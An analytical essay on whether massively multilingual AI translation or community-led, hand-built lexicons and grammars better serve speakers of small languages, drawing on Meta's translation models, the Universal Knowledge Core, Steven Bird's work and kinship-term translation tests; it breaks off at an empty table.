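# Top-down AI development and community-led language technology

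## Two ways to build language technology

Language technology is software that processes human language, such as dictionaries, spelling checkers, translation, speech recognition and chatbots. People speak more than 7,000 languages, most of which have little or none of this software. Companies and universities have mainly responded by extending one general AI method to as many languages as possible, with little change for each. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a model that translates among 202 languages, and in March 2026 it presented a successor for more than 1,600. A smaller number of linguists, engineers and speakers work on one language at a time. They make dictionaries, grammars, recordings and sometimes models, and the speakers have a say in what the work is for.

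### The size of the gap

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much of it exists online. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) compares speaker numbers with Wikipedia article counts from February 2023. Swahili had about 80 million speakers and 76,417 articles, or one article for roughly every 1,050 speakers. Breton, a Celtic language of western France, had about 200,000 speakers and 78,361 articles, or one for every two or three speakers.

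The Swahili edition has since overtaken the Breton one, with about 140,000 articles to Breton's roughly 92,000 by December 2026. Using the same speaker numbers, though, Breton still has more than 250 times as many articles per speaker. Article counts also don't measure length or quality, and Bella and colleagues warn that machine translation produced some of the text on Wikipedia.

Counts of AI models show a similar imbalance. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, using yearly snapshots up to December 2025. Breton had as many models as Igbo, a language of about 31 million people, most of them in Nigeria. The site had no models for 2,171 languages. Among languages with at least one, the number of speakers accounted for only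 about 30 per cent of the variation in the number of models (with both on a logarithmic scale). Small European languages had unusually many models for their size, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. These counts show where people have tried to build models, but some of the models may work badly.

Engineers call a language "low-resource" when it has little digital text or speech to train on. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, object that the phrase makes a lack of investment look like a defect of the language. They compare Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and very little online content, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal. They also count roughly 2,000 languages as strong offline but nearly absent online, and describe these as languages with millions of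 speakers. That cannot be true of most of them, because the cut-off for "strong" is the median language, and half of the world's languages have fewer than about ten thousand speakers.

### Resources written by hand

A hand-built resource is a dictionary, lexicon, grammar or rule set that people who know the language write themselves. Unlike a printed dictionary, a lexicon for computers links each word to a meaning, and each meaning to other meanings, in a form that a program can follow.

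Bella and colleagues use rice as their example. Swahili has *mchele* for uncooked rice and *wali* for cooked rice, but no general word for both. An editor who enters *mchele* attaches it to the concept "uncooked rice" and marks that concept as narrower than "rice". The editor also records a lexical gap at "rice", which is a meaning that has its own word in one language and none in another. Other fields describe the form of words. For instance, the Italian entry *riso* can point to *risone*, rice still in its husk, which is formed by adding a suffix to *riso*. When many languages share one set of concepts, a program can go directly from the Swahili word for uncooked rice to the Japanese one, and it can use recorded gaps to detect when a word has no direct equivalent.

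A grammar rule covers a whole pattern. Many Swahili nouns for people begin with *m-* in the singular and *wa-* in the plural, and the verb changes with them: *mtoto anasoma*, "the child is reading", becomes *watoto wanasoma*, "the children are reading". A linguist can write this as an instruction to swap the noun's prefix and adjust the verb to match. A grammar checker with that instruction will accept *watoto wanasoma* and flag *watoto anasoma* without needing a large collection of text, even if nobody has typed either sentence before. But somebody has to know the language well enough to write the rule and then deal with words like *mwalimu*, "teacher", whose plural is *walimu*, so the resource grows only as fast as people can write it.

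### Systems trained on examples

A trained system learns patterns from a corpus, a collection of text or recorded speech. Translation systems depend mainly on parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes how the Hula community of Papua New Guinea, about 10,000 speakers, is collecting English sentences paired with Hula translations. In training, the program receives an English sentence and predicts the translation piece by piece. It then compares its prediction with the human translation and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the next prediction is a little closer. With enough plurals in the corpus, it learns to form them correctly without being given a rule.

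Small languages seldom have enough data of any kind. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta tried to get round this for its 202-language model. The team began with text from public collections of web pages. A trained language-identification program labelled each paragraph, then each sentence, and the team discarded any sentence whose label disagreed with its paragraph's. This removes mislabelled text, but it also removes writing that mixes languages, as many bilingual people do every day. Another program converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and paired sentences from different languages whose lists were similar. For 39 languages, the team also paid for a smaller set of human translations. It then trained one model on all the languages together.

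Training languages together matters because of transfer. The model uses one set of internal numbers for every language, so what it learns from a large language can help with a small related one, as Hindi might help with Bhojpuri. Developers also adjust how often each language appears in training. In the data for Meta's language-identification program, English made up 10.1 per cent and Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, 0.06 per cent. The team drew sentences from each language in proportion to *p*^0.3, where *p* is the language's share of the data. This cuts the ratio between English and Minangkabau from about 170 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The program sees the same Minangkabau sentences more often, but no new ones.

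Transfer helps more with reading a language than with writing it. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Meta's 1,600-language successor, reports that models can often make sense of a language they have rarely met and still fail to produce it. A model can use resemblances to other languages to understand a text, but it needs the actual words and endings to write one. To get more examples, the team used Bible translations and other public collections, new human translations, and back-translation, in which a model translates existing text into another language and the original and its translation become an artificial training pair. The team notes that the existing collections lean heavily towards religious and formal writing.

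In practice, the methods overlap. Meta's 2022 language-identification program, for example, combined its trained model with a few handwritten rules, which the team added after people reported errors.

### Three scores

Research on trained systems relies on automatic scores, and three of them recur in the evidence:

- **BLEU**, for translation, measures how many of the machine's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in a human translation of the same text, with a penalty for output that is too short. Higher is better.
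- **chrF**, also for translation, measures overlap in short sequences of characters, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending earns partial credit. A variant, chrF++, adds single words and word pairs. Higher is better.
- **Word error rate**, for speech recognition, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Lower is better.

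BLEU and chrF compare strings of letters, and both Bella and colleagues and Alastruey and colleagues caution that these scores measure meaning poorly. If a program uses *mchele*, which means uncooked rice, for the rice on somebody's plate, the translation may lose only a few points. The scores also require a human translation for comparison. According to Alastruey and colleagues, the standard test sets cover only 200 to 300 languages, so most languages have had few translations to score against.

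### Who decides, and how the tool is made

Disputes about scaling often conflate two questions. One is who sets the goals, chooses the methods and owns the results. The other is whether people write the tool by hand or train it on examples. Bella and colleagues, for instance, criticise mainstream research in a single passage both for its data-driven methods and for excluding linguists and native speakers. These often occur together, but neither requires the other. *Plurification in/of language technology* (Koch and Giunchiglia, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, treats them separately. It puts model design and training in one layer of its analysis, and funding, annotation labour and control of data in another.

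Crossing the two questions gives four combinations.

| | Trained on examples | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders decide** | Meta's No Language Left Behind translation model | Wordnets translated from English |
| **The community decides** | Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recogniser | A local lexicon made under LiveLanguage |

Meta's model is the standard example of a top-down agenda, in which companies, funders or researchers outside the language community set the goals and methods. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, also used machine learning, but it trained its speech recogniser on recordings contributed by speakers and kept control of the data. LiveLanguage, an initiative of Bella and colleagues, builds lexicons, including one for Scottish Gaelic. Under its ethics policy, local communities set the goals and keep the intellectual property.

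A wordnet is a lexicon organised by meaning. The original, Princeton WordNet, covers English, and several multilingual databases attach the words of other languages to its roughly 100,000 meanings. Their developers chose it because no comparable resource covered as many meanings. But such a database cannot record a distinction that English does not make, so it links the separate Swahili words for raw and cooked rice to the same meaning, "rice". Building the databases by hand did not prevent this, because the editors took their list of meanings from English.

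Control of a tool can also shift after it is built. Meta published its 2022 model openly, and Alastruey and colleagues mention community projects that have since adapted it. All this limits what any one success can prove. If a recogniser under Māori control works well, that is evidence for community control but not for writing rules by hand.

### Five levels of involvement

"The community decides" is too crude a description, since almost any project can claim to have involved speakers. Olewale and colleagues derive a scale from the answers to four questions about a project: who started it, who shaped its goals and methods, who leads the daily work, and who owns and controls the data.

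1. Outsiders consult community members, for instance before the launch, and run the project themselves.
2. Community members contribute data or feedback, while outsiders plan and control the work.
3. Community members lead the daily work, but the design comes from outside.
4. Outsiders start the project, and the community's priorities substantially reshape its goals, methods and outputs.
5. The community starts the project, makes the decisions, does the work and governs the data.

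Co-design, in which speakers and developers jointly decide what to build and how, corresponds roughly to Level 4. Projects at Level 5 are fully community-led. Olewale and colleagues place Vavanagi, the Hula project they run, at Level 5, and put none of the six earlier projects in their comparison above Level 4. Their rating of Vavanagi is a self-assessment, though readers can at least check it using the four questions.

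They do not rate Meta's 2022 model, but Level 2 seems about right. Costa-jussà and colleagues interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages, but Meta did the planning. Most of the speakers were immigrants in the United States and Europe, and 17 were technology workers. A LiveLanguage project could belong at Level 4 or 5, depending on who proposed it.

A project can be community-led in some respects and not in others, but the scale gives it a single level. A project on Meher and Woirata is rated Level 3. Community members led the daily work and shared control of the data, but outsiders had started and designed the project. The level also doesn't indicate which techniques a project uses. The Hula project, for example, is at the top of the scale and plans to use its sentences to train a translation model.

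### Three claims

Paula Helm, Gábor Bella and others who criticise scaling make three claims that evidence could support or undermine.

1. **Hand-built, co-designed resources suit local needs better than AI built to scale.** It would count against this if speakers who had both kinds of tool for the same task found the scaled one more useful, or if it made fewer serious errors in work they care about. So would surveys in which speakers mainly ask for things that no dictionary or rule set can supply. The claim also joins a method to a form of control, and a good trained system under community control would support only the part about control.

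2. **Researchers, funders and companies rarely judge such resources competitive.** A steady record of leading conferences, funders and firms accepting them on equal terms with trained systems would count against this. Defeat in a fair test would not, because the claim is about how people judge these resources. It would suggest that the judgement was correct.

3. **Academic and commercial incentives decide which problems get studied.** This would look doubtful if careful work on a single language won publication and money as readily as work on hundreds. "Decide" is also a strong word. If public language policy explains much of the pattern, as the position of Breton and other small European languages suggests it might, then incentives in universities and companies are at most one cause among several.

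## The argument that scaling misses what communities need

The claim that hand-built, co-designed resources suit local needs better rests on a general argument about what happens when a method scales. Helm, Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity and Language Technology*, made the argument at length and revised it the following year. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A method can extend to hundreds of languages with little change only if it leaves out what is particular to each language and place.
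2. Some of what it leaves out consists of meanings that speakers need.
3. The people who choose the problems and methods are mostly not speakers, so they are unlikely to notice the loss or to make it a priority.
4. Therefore the number of languages covered can grow while the tools fit their speakers no better.

The conclusion follows, but it is too weak to justify a preference for hand-built resources. It establishes only that coverage can improve without fit improving, even if the two usually improve together. The preference also requires evidence that hand-built resources keep what scaling loses, and that speakers value this more than whatever else a scaled system offers them.

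The group also define the fault narrowly. They first called it techno-linguistic bias and later language modelling bias, and it exists when a tool is by design unable to represent or process some languages as well as others. They exclude a shortage of text because they expect people who see the problem as missing data to collect more and feed it to the same models. But this makes their case harder to prove. If a large model does badly in a small language, the cause may simply be lack of text, and a critic has to show that the design would still do worse in that language with an equal amount.

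They do cite a case of this kind. Before training, a program splits words into pieces, and the standard method keeps together the strings of letters that occur most often. In experiments, models using this method learned more slowly in languages that build long words out of many parts. When researchers substituted a program that follows the language's own word parts, the models could learn from less text. Using one design for all languages did put some of them at a disadvantage, but the remedy was still a trained system, one with better knowledge of the language.

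### Scalable and meaningful diversity

Helm and colleagues take their idea of scale from the anthropologist Anna Tsing. In *On Nonscalability* (2012), she calls something scalable if it can expand "without distorting the framework". Her main example, which she develops in her 2015 book *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, is the sugar plantation of colonial Brazil. Portuguese planters exterminated the local people and plants, then grew cane from cuttings, so every plant was a clone. They brought in enslaved Africans, who had no local ties and so no established escape routes. With interchangeable plants and workers, the planters could repeat the arrangement across the warm regions of the world. Tsing contrasts the plantation with the matsutake, an expensive mushroom that grows only in partnership with the roots of certain trees. Japanese institutes had spent millions of yen trying unsuccessfully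 to farm it.

Tsing writes that scalability banishes "meaningful diversity", by which she means diversity that might change things. Helm and colleagues contrast this with scalable diversity, which admits only what fits the existing standard. For example, a speaker in South India may have to choose among 16 words for a cousin, depending on gender, age and side of the family. If a multilingual database has a single entry for "cousin", its editors can attach all 16 words to it and count one more language as covered, which is scalable diversity. They could instead add 16 new meanings, which would change the structure for every language in the database and show that English has no word for any of them.

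The distinction between scalable and nonscalable describes two ways of growing, and Tsing warns that it would be "a huge mistake" to assume that scalable is bad and nonscalable good. She observes that unregulated loggers, whose work is nonscalable, destroy forests faster than scientific foresters do. A local dictionary could also be nonscalable and still be carelessly made.

Helm and colleagues also describe a counterexample to the idea that wide coverage must leave out local distinctions. A team that included Bella and Giunchiglia used detailed local field studies to produce kinship vocabularies for 600 languages. The method was general, but it kept these distinctions because its designers had made room for them. What a method leaves out seems to depend on its design at least as much as on how many languages it covers.

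Engineers who favour scaling can add that small languages gain from transfer between languages, which a tool built for one language would lack. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scaling only harms them.

It is less clear how much carries over from one language to another. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English and Swahili on nine kinds of social bias. The same model produced stereotypes at different rates in the two languages, and its completions of a prompt differed in meaning. A model that behaves well in English therefore may not behave well in Swahili.

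*Artificially Fluent* (2025) compared a model trained only on Swahili with an English model given Swahili texts translated into English. The Swahili model misclassified 0.36 per cent of texts and the English model 1.47 per cent, about four times as many. Both error rates are low, though, and translation mistakes could explain part of the gap. The comparison also provides little evidence about transfer between languages, because neither model had learned from several languages at once.

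Transfer can't supply a meaning that the larger language doesn't have. A model won't learn the Swahili distinction between raw and cooked rice from English, but it might learn it from a neighbouring language that makes the same distinction, if it has enough text in that language.

### Missing words and missing ideas

Helm and colleagues use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of hermeneutical injustice to explain why lost meanings matter. People suffer this injustice when they can't make sense of an important part of their experience, or get others to understand it, because their society has no shared concept for it. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. When asked why she had left, Wood could only cite personal reasons, and the authorities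 rejected her claim for unemployment insurance.

Language technology creates a somewhat different problem, because a Māori speaker has the word that Wood lacked but is using a machine that handles it badly. The speaker can still talk to other Māori speakers. Serious harm is most likely where someone depends on the machine and can't correct it, as in the group's example of an asylum claim that relies on automatic translation.

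People can express an idea even if their language has no single word for it. Helm and colleagues give the Māori word *teina* as one that English can express only approximately. They explain that it means an elder brother when a man says it and an elder sister when a woman does. That is the meaning of *tuakana*; a *teina* is a younger sibling of the same sex. The mistake is a small argument for asking speakers of the language, but a short English phrase is enough to explain both words. The linguist Roman Jakobson argued more generally in 1959 that languages differ mainly in what they oblige people to express and much less in what they allow.

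A language model can paraphrase in the same way, so the group's original statement that biased systems "can only express" the concepts of dominant cultures was too strong. The group later softened it to say that such systems are limited in expressing what matters to other communities.

Paraphrase helps less when a program has to write in the language that makes the distinction. Everyday Hungarian has separate words for an elder and a younger brother, so a program translating "brother" has to choose between them. The group report that a mainstream translation program turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence meaning "My elder brother is three years younger than me".

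In this sentence the English contains the answer, so a better model could get it right without a dictionary. "My brother is coming" is harder because the English doesn't contain the answer. A human translator would have to ask, guess or fall back on a rare general word. Hand-built work could help here, since a lexicon that records the gap could prompt a program to ask. But a developer could also train a model to ask, so the example doesn't settle which method is better.

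### Whether AI can capture local knowledge

The group's boldest claim is that no AI, however sophisticated, can capture situated knowledge, which is knowledge that belongs to a particular place and way of life. One of their examples is that Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise, so *saa moja*, "hour one", is seven in the morning. Translating it as "one o'clock" would be six hours off. But the system can be explained in one sentence, and a program can apply it by adding six hours. If "capture" means stating the knowledge correctly, the example counts against the claim.

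The claim is more plausible if capturing knowledge means using it well in a new situation. Someone may have to choose the right term for a relative who is a cousin on both sides of the family, or recognise that a story belongs to another clan and leave it untold. Researchers could test this by asking speakers to write questions about kinship, food and places that no published text answers, and to supply any background a newcomer would need. A trained system and knowledgeable members of the community would both answer, and other speakers would judge the answers without knowing which came from the system. If the system did as well as the people, that one result would show the claim to be false for that community and subject, because the claim covers every possible AI. For the same reason, failures by existing systems can't prove it.

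Some people may mean that a machine can't have the standing of an elder, who answers to the community for what they pass on. That may well be true, and no test score could refute it, because it concerns authority rather than accuracy. But a dictionary lacks that standing too, and its entries are at least as far removed as a machine's output from the situations in which people use a word.

In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Steven Bird, a computer scientist and linguist at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia, reaches a similar position from a different starting point. He writes that there is "no path from textual sequences to meaning", because meaning depends on people's relationships, histories and surroundings. He applies this both to handwritten grammars, which treat language as code, and to trained models, which treat it as data. His argument therefore gives no reason to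 prefer a handwritten lexicon to a language model. It is also hard to test as it stands. Programs trained on text produce usable translations, so Bird must have a richer sense of "meaning" in mind, and he would need to say what a system without it could never do.

Bird's example of a grandmother is more persuasive. A woman in Switzerland wanted to learn about traditional food from her grandmother in Nigeria, and a scholar suggested that a translation app could remove the language barrier. Bird asked which of more than 20 Yorùbá dialects the app would use, and how it would cope with untranslatable names for ingredients or with remarks that only the family would understand. These difficulties don't make the app impossible. More importantly, the woman already mixed some Yorùbá into her English and wanted to learn more, and even a perfect translation would not have taught her the language.

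### Who chooses the problems

Helm and colleagues object that researchers in Western universities and companies set the goals, while speakers mostly check or test the results. They attribute this to academic incentives and commercial pressure. Outsiders don't always choose badly, and few English speakers had any say in the design of the software they use. A company that wants customers who speak a large language also has an incentive to listen to their complaints. That incentive is much weaker for a language with 2,000 speakers, so the objection is strongest for languages with the smallest markets.

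*Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) describes a case where outsiders misunderstood the problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Australian authorities told Yolŋu people in the north of the country to wash their hands and "stand apart from each other". Many lived in overcrowded houses where standing apart made little sense, and an instruction to stay in family groups would have been more useful. Yolŋu elders also complained that the authorities had chosen one person to spread the news, bypassing the people whose job it was to decide such things. A better translation system would have delivered the same bad instruction more fluently, and a better dictionary wouldn't have helped either. The case supports giving local people a say in what the message is, but it isn't evidence for or against building tools by hand.

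Handing the decision to a community is also difficult. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) writes, "No community speaks with a single voice." He warns that outsiders who form relationships can unwittingly side with particular clans or gatekeepers, and that decisions about how to write a language can be especially sensitive. Co-design can give people a way to argue about such things, but there may be no single answer to what the community needs, and co-design can't guarantee a tool that suits everyone.

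Speakers who take control of their language technology often choose machine learning. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (2024), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, points to two research groups, Masakhane for African languages and AmericasNLP for Indigenous languages of the Americas. Both aim to let communities contribute to language tools and benefit from them. Pursuit's *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* describes a prototype phone app from Curtin University that identifies plants and gives their names in Noongar, a language of south-western Australia.

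Writers who care most about how a project treats people don't insist on a particular technique. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) starts from the principle that work on Indigenous languages should primarily serve Indigenous communities and be accountable to them. The argument about who decides is therefore a good argument for co-design, but it doesn't affect the case for hand-building.

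### Local languages and trade languages

Bird makes another argument that doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. Speakers of small oral languages usually also know a trade language, a widely shared language for talking with people from elsewhere. They use the local language for family life and passing on knowledge, and the trade language for commerce, schooling and health care. Translation and speech recognition are mainly useful for dealing with the outside world. Bird therefore concludes that developers should build those tools for trade languages and ask local communities what else might be useful.

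In 2020 this was one recommendation among several. Two years later Bird developed it using the example of a tsunami warning. Software only translates the warning from one standardised language into another, such as French into English. People who understand English then explain it in the regional trade language, and others who know both the trade language and a local one pass it on in the local language. The people relaying the message can also adapt it, which matters because the standard advice may be wrong. On the Indonesian island of Flores, villagers who obeyed an instruction to run to higher ground could have died in landslides.

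Bird argues that when information travels the other way, the weak point is software that can't handle the local form of the trade language. The University of Western Australia's *‘We gotta act white’* supports this with interviews in which speakers of Aboriginal English described having to change how they spoke before a phone would play music or call a relative. But Aboriginal English is the first and only language of many Aboriginal children, so the distinction between a language for home and a language for outsiders isn't always clear. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) avoids the problem by asking developers to support whichever variety Indigenous people prefer.

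Bird's later papers make the same argument more firmly. In 2022 he declined to assign each language permanently to one role, and accepted that some local languages may acquire schools, literature and the usual software. By 2024 he was dividing the world into about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and widespread literacy, and 6,500 oral ones with purely local functions, though he allowed for translation between neighbouring languages whose speakers share many concepts. *Envisioning NLP for Intercultural Climate Communication* (Bird, Aquino and Gumbula, 2024) applies the argument to climate change, and objects to treating climate communication as a job for machine translation into ever smaller languages. In his current project, Bird is looking for a course between "naive acceptance and outright refusal" of AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI and Indigenous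 Languages*.

The division between institutional and oral languages is not clear-cut. Bird and Yibarbuk (2024), in *Centering the Speech Community*, count 490 institutional languages and 5,241 oral languages that children still learn. But nearly a third of the oral languages (1,637) are classed as "developing", which means they already have some standardised writing. These languages have a median population of 34,100, and some of their speakers may well want a spelling checker or a translator.

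The argument also depends on how many people know a trade language. Bird cites an estimate that at least half of the world's population speaks more than one language, but the estimate isn't specific to speakers of small languages and doesn't measure how well they know their other language. Old people, young children and people with little schooling seem the least likely to know a trade language. They would have to rely on a bilingual relative, which may be fine for a tsunami warning but is much less comfortable in a doctor's surgery. A reviewer of Bird and Yibarbuk's work asked what happens when newcomers and locals have no language in common. Bird and Yibarbuk replied that reviewers shouldn't expect findings from one place to apply everywhere. That is a fair defence of a local study, but it doesn't answer the question for anyone planning services across a region.

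Better tools for trade languages could also draw people away from their own. Bird recognises a version of this risk. He says that technology for a local language needs to serve functions the dominant language doesn't already fill, or people will slip back into the dominant one. He adds that the field doesn't systematically evaluate whether language technology helps endangered languages survive, which leaves both him and his opponents with little evidence.

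Bird's argument opposes scaling only beyond a certain point, though it is sometimes taken as a case against scaling in general. The 490 institutional languages include 172 that people use for wider communication, with a median of about 885,000 speakers, and few of these have nearly as much support as English. Bird's reasoning favours extending speech recognition and translation to all 490, which would be a large scaling project. His objections would apply more to a model for 1,600 languages.

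### Languages with tens of millions of speakers

Much of the case against scaling comes from work with small Indigenous communities. Bella and colleagues point out that Swahili and Bengali, which have tens of millions of speakers or more, are in a different situation. Bird quotes a similar complaint that it is "ridiculous" to use the term "low-resource" for both Tamil, which has 75 million speakers and a written tradition going back thousands of years, and Cree, which has 75,000 speakers and few written texts.

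Swahili is a trade language across much of East Africa. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* estimates that more than 100 million people speak it, which is higher than some other estimates. Yet Swahili makes up about 0.01 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, while English makes up 42.6 per cent. By Bird's reasoning, a trade language like Swahili should have translation and speech recognition. The shortage of text is a serious obstacle to building these tools, and collecting more is a sensible response, even though Helm and colleagues exclude such shortages from their definition of bias.

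Co-design also works differently at this size. Fifty people can meet and decide what they want from a recording project, but 100 million people in several countries can't. Someone has to choose who speaks for them and which variety of Swahili the tool will use. *Artificially Fluent* notes that a model built for the Swahili spoken in Nairobi could make more mistakes with the Swahili spoken in Dar es Salaam.

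Waiting for carefully made tools also does harm, and the harm grows as more people wait. Someone who can't read a vaccine notice because no translator exists is excluded too. But a bad tool can cause harm that wouldn't have happened without it. CDT reports that English-centred systems have given inaccurate medical advice in Hindi and that mistranslated Arabic led to a wrongful arrest. Both languages have very many speakers, so size alone doesn't prevent such errors.

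Whether a flawed tool is better than none depends on what people use it for and whether they can spot its mistakes. A rough translation is often good enough for following the news. It is much riskier in a hospital or a police station, where the person relying on it may have no way to check it. Developers could release a scaled system for uses such as reading the news and keep it out of settings like hospitals and police stations while speakers build and test something better.

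## The LiveLanguage lexicon and what its measurements show

Bella and colleagues' own project, LiveLanguage, is the main practical example behind the claim that hand-built, co-designed work serves speakers better. The University of Trento in Italy was coordinating it in 2024. LiveLanguage helps local institutions make lexicons for computers and collects these lexicons in the Universal Knowledge Core (UKC), a database that links words across languages by meaning. In early 2024 the UKC held about 1.9 million words from more than 2,100 languages. The group uses the UKC to argue that a database can cover many languages without forcing them into English categories, and has devised a formula for comparing it with other systems.

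### Linking words through a hub

Linking every language directly to every other would take a separate set of links for each pair in each direction, or about 4.4 million sets for 2,100 languages. Makers of multilingual databases avoid this by linking each language to one central list of meanings, called a hub. Giunchiglia, Bella and colleagues (2023) point out in *Representing interlingual meaning in lexical databases* that using a hub means assuming that two words linked to the same meaning, such as a Swahili word and a Japanese word, are translations of each other.

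Using English as the hub produces wrong translations for rice. Swahili separates raw *mchele* from cooked *wali*, and Japanese has *kome* for raw rice, *gohan* for cooked rice and *genmai* for brown rice. If all five words link to the single English meaning "rice", the database implies six Swahili–Japanese translations, but only *mchele* with *kome* and *wali* with *gohan* are right. A program that translates *wali* by picking one of the three Japanese words at random has a two-in-three chance of choosing a word for raw grain.

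The UKC has a hub too, but its editors can add concepts for which English has no word, such as "uncooked rice". Each language has its own lexicon, whose words attach to these shared concepts. French *riz* attaches to "rice", while Swahili *mchele* and Japanese *kome* attach to "uncooked rice".

The Swahili lexicon records a gap at "rice" to show that the language has no single word for it, whereas a blank entry may only mean that nobody has added the word yet. A translation program can use the gap as a signal to choose between *mchele* (raw rice) and *wali* (cooked rice) from the context. Google Translate had no such signal when Giunchiglia and colleagues tried it, and it translated "This rice is tasty" into the Swahili for "This raw rice is tasty".

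Some concepts stay outside the shared layer. The Japanese lexicon has its own concept for raw brown rice (*genmai*), attached below the shared concept "uncooked rice". A program translating *genmai* into Swahili can go up one level to the shared concept and use its Swahili word, *mchele*, which is less exact but still correct. Bella and colleagues allow for local concepts because they doubt that anyone could fit the ideas of every society into one coherent scheme.

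Replacing English with a different hub language wouldn't solve the problem. IndoWordNet, a database for the languages of India, takes its shared meanings from Hindi, which has eight words for cousins. Chinese also has eight, but the choice among them depends partly on whether the cousin is older or younger than the speaker, which makes no difference in Hindi.

### A formula for bias

To compare how evenly systems serve different languages, Bella and colleagues need a task, similar inputs in each language and a score for each language's results. They define language modelling bias as the standard deviation of those scores (roughly, how far they typically lie from their average) divided by the mean:

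*bias = standard deviation ÷ mean*

Statisticians call this the coefficient of variation. It is zero when every language gets the same score, and it rises as the scores spread out.

As its example for machine translation, the group reuses an experiment on kinship terms from Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022), *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*. They adapted 50 English sentences containing these terms from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and ran them through Google Translate into five languages. Then they counted how many steps in a hierarchy of kinship concepts separated the translated word's meaning from the intended one. If a sentence is about a younger brother and the Mongolian version has *akh*, "elder brother", the distance is 2, because the path goes up from "elder brother" to "brother" and then down to "younger brother".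 A correct word has a distance of 0.

The average distance was 0.34 for Russian, 0.38 for Japanese, 0.90 for Korean, 1.06 for Hungarian and 1.12 for Mongolian. These figures have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so the bias is 0.49.

The Hungarian mistranslation of "My brother is three years younger than me" comes from the same paper. On 20 December 2021, Google Translate made the same mistake in Japanese, Korean and Mongolian, but got the Russian right because *brat* covers brothers of any age. The Korean version also implied that the speaker was male. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar error in Javanese, where "my sister is ten years older than me" became "my younger sibling is ten years older than me".

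Khishigsuren and colleagues conclude that lexical gaps are a weak point of machine translation, because sentences containing one had larger average distances than the full set. But gaps seem to have caused less than half of the total distance in Mongolian. They counted 12 gaps there, with an average distance of 1.33, or about 16 steps in total if each gap was in a separate sentence. All 50 sentences averaged 1.12, or 56 steps, so about 40 steps came from sentences where Mongolian did have a word for the concept. In Hungarian, such sentences accounted for slightly more than half of the total. This looks like a general weakness in translating into these languages, and a list of gaps would fix only part of it.

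The distance also doesn't distinguish translations that are too general from those that are too specific. Translating "brother" as "sibling" loses information, whereas translating it as "elder brother" adds something that may be false. Khishigsuren and colleagues consider the false addition worse, but both translations are one step from "brother" in a hierarchy that runs from "sibling" to "brother" to "elder brother".

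### Databases and older language models

Bella and colleagues measured what each lexical database's design could represent, regardless of the data it contained. They used 32 concepts from six subject areas in nine languages, including English, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese and Mongolian. Each language had either a word or a gap for each concept, for a total of 160 words and 128 gaps. The score was the percentage of correct links between languages that the design could represent, including links to broader or narrower meanings and links showing that no equivalent exists.

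| Database | Source of shared meanings | Links it could represent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Multilingual Wordnet | English | 49–68% | 0.120 |
| IndoWordNet | Hindi | 59–76% | 0.079 |
| BabelNet | No single language | 77–83% | 0.031 |
| Open Multilingual Wordnet 2 | No single language | 86–92% | 0.023 |

The pattern supports the argument about hubs. The English-based database could represent 68 per cent of the links for English but only 49 to 51 per cent for the Asian languages, and the Hindi-based one did best with Indian languages. But a database can do well on this test with very little content. When Giunchiglia and colleagues reviewed the second Open Multilingual Wordnet in early 2023, they knew of no content that its developers had released beyond that of the first version.

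The UKC's bias was zero. Bella and colleagues say they expected this because they designed the UKC to overcome the limitations that the test detects. The result confirms that the design works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the UKC has the words a Swahili speaker needs.

For language models, the group took accuracy figures from a 2023 test by Ester Hlavnova and Sebastian Ruder, in which five Google models answered about 10,000 questions in each of 12 languages. The bias was 0.22 for mT5-XXL. It was 0.31, 0.23 and 0.08 for the small, medium and large versions of PaLM, and 0.05 for PaLM-2, the strongest of the five. The better models also performed more evenly across the languages, which weakens a general case against scaling. However, all 12 languages have millions of speakers, so the test doesn't measure how the models perform in small languages.

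Only the database test isolates bias in the group's narrower sense, which covers the effect of design and excludes differences that arise from the amount of training text. Bella and colleagues explain that to isolate the effect of design in a trained system, researchers would typically have to retrain it on equal amounts of text in each language. They acknowledge that their figures for the language models depend largely on training data, and the same must be true of Google Translate.

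### Kinship terms in newer models

All these results date from before 2025. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested five more recent models in Hindi, Korean and Tamil. They asked each model to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to relatives, and stated the exact relationship in the prompt. For example, a Hindi greeting to "my father's elder brother" should contain *tau* rather than *chacha*, which means a father's younger brother. Each model made 462 attempts, and a program checked whether an accepted term appeared in each text.

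The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. Pardasani and Singh did not calculate bias, so the last column is calculated from their counts using Bella and colleagues' formula.

| Model | Hindi | Korean | Tamil | Overall | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
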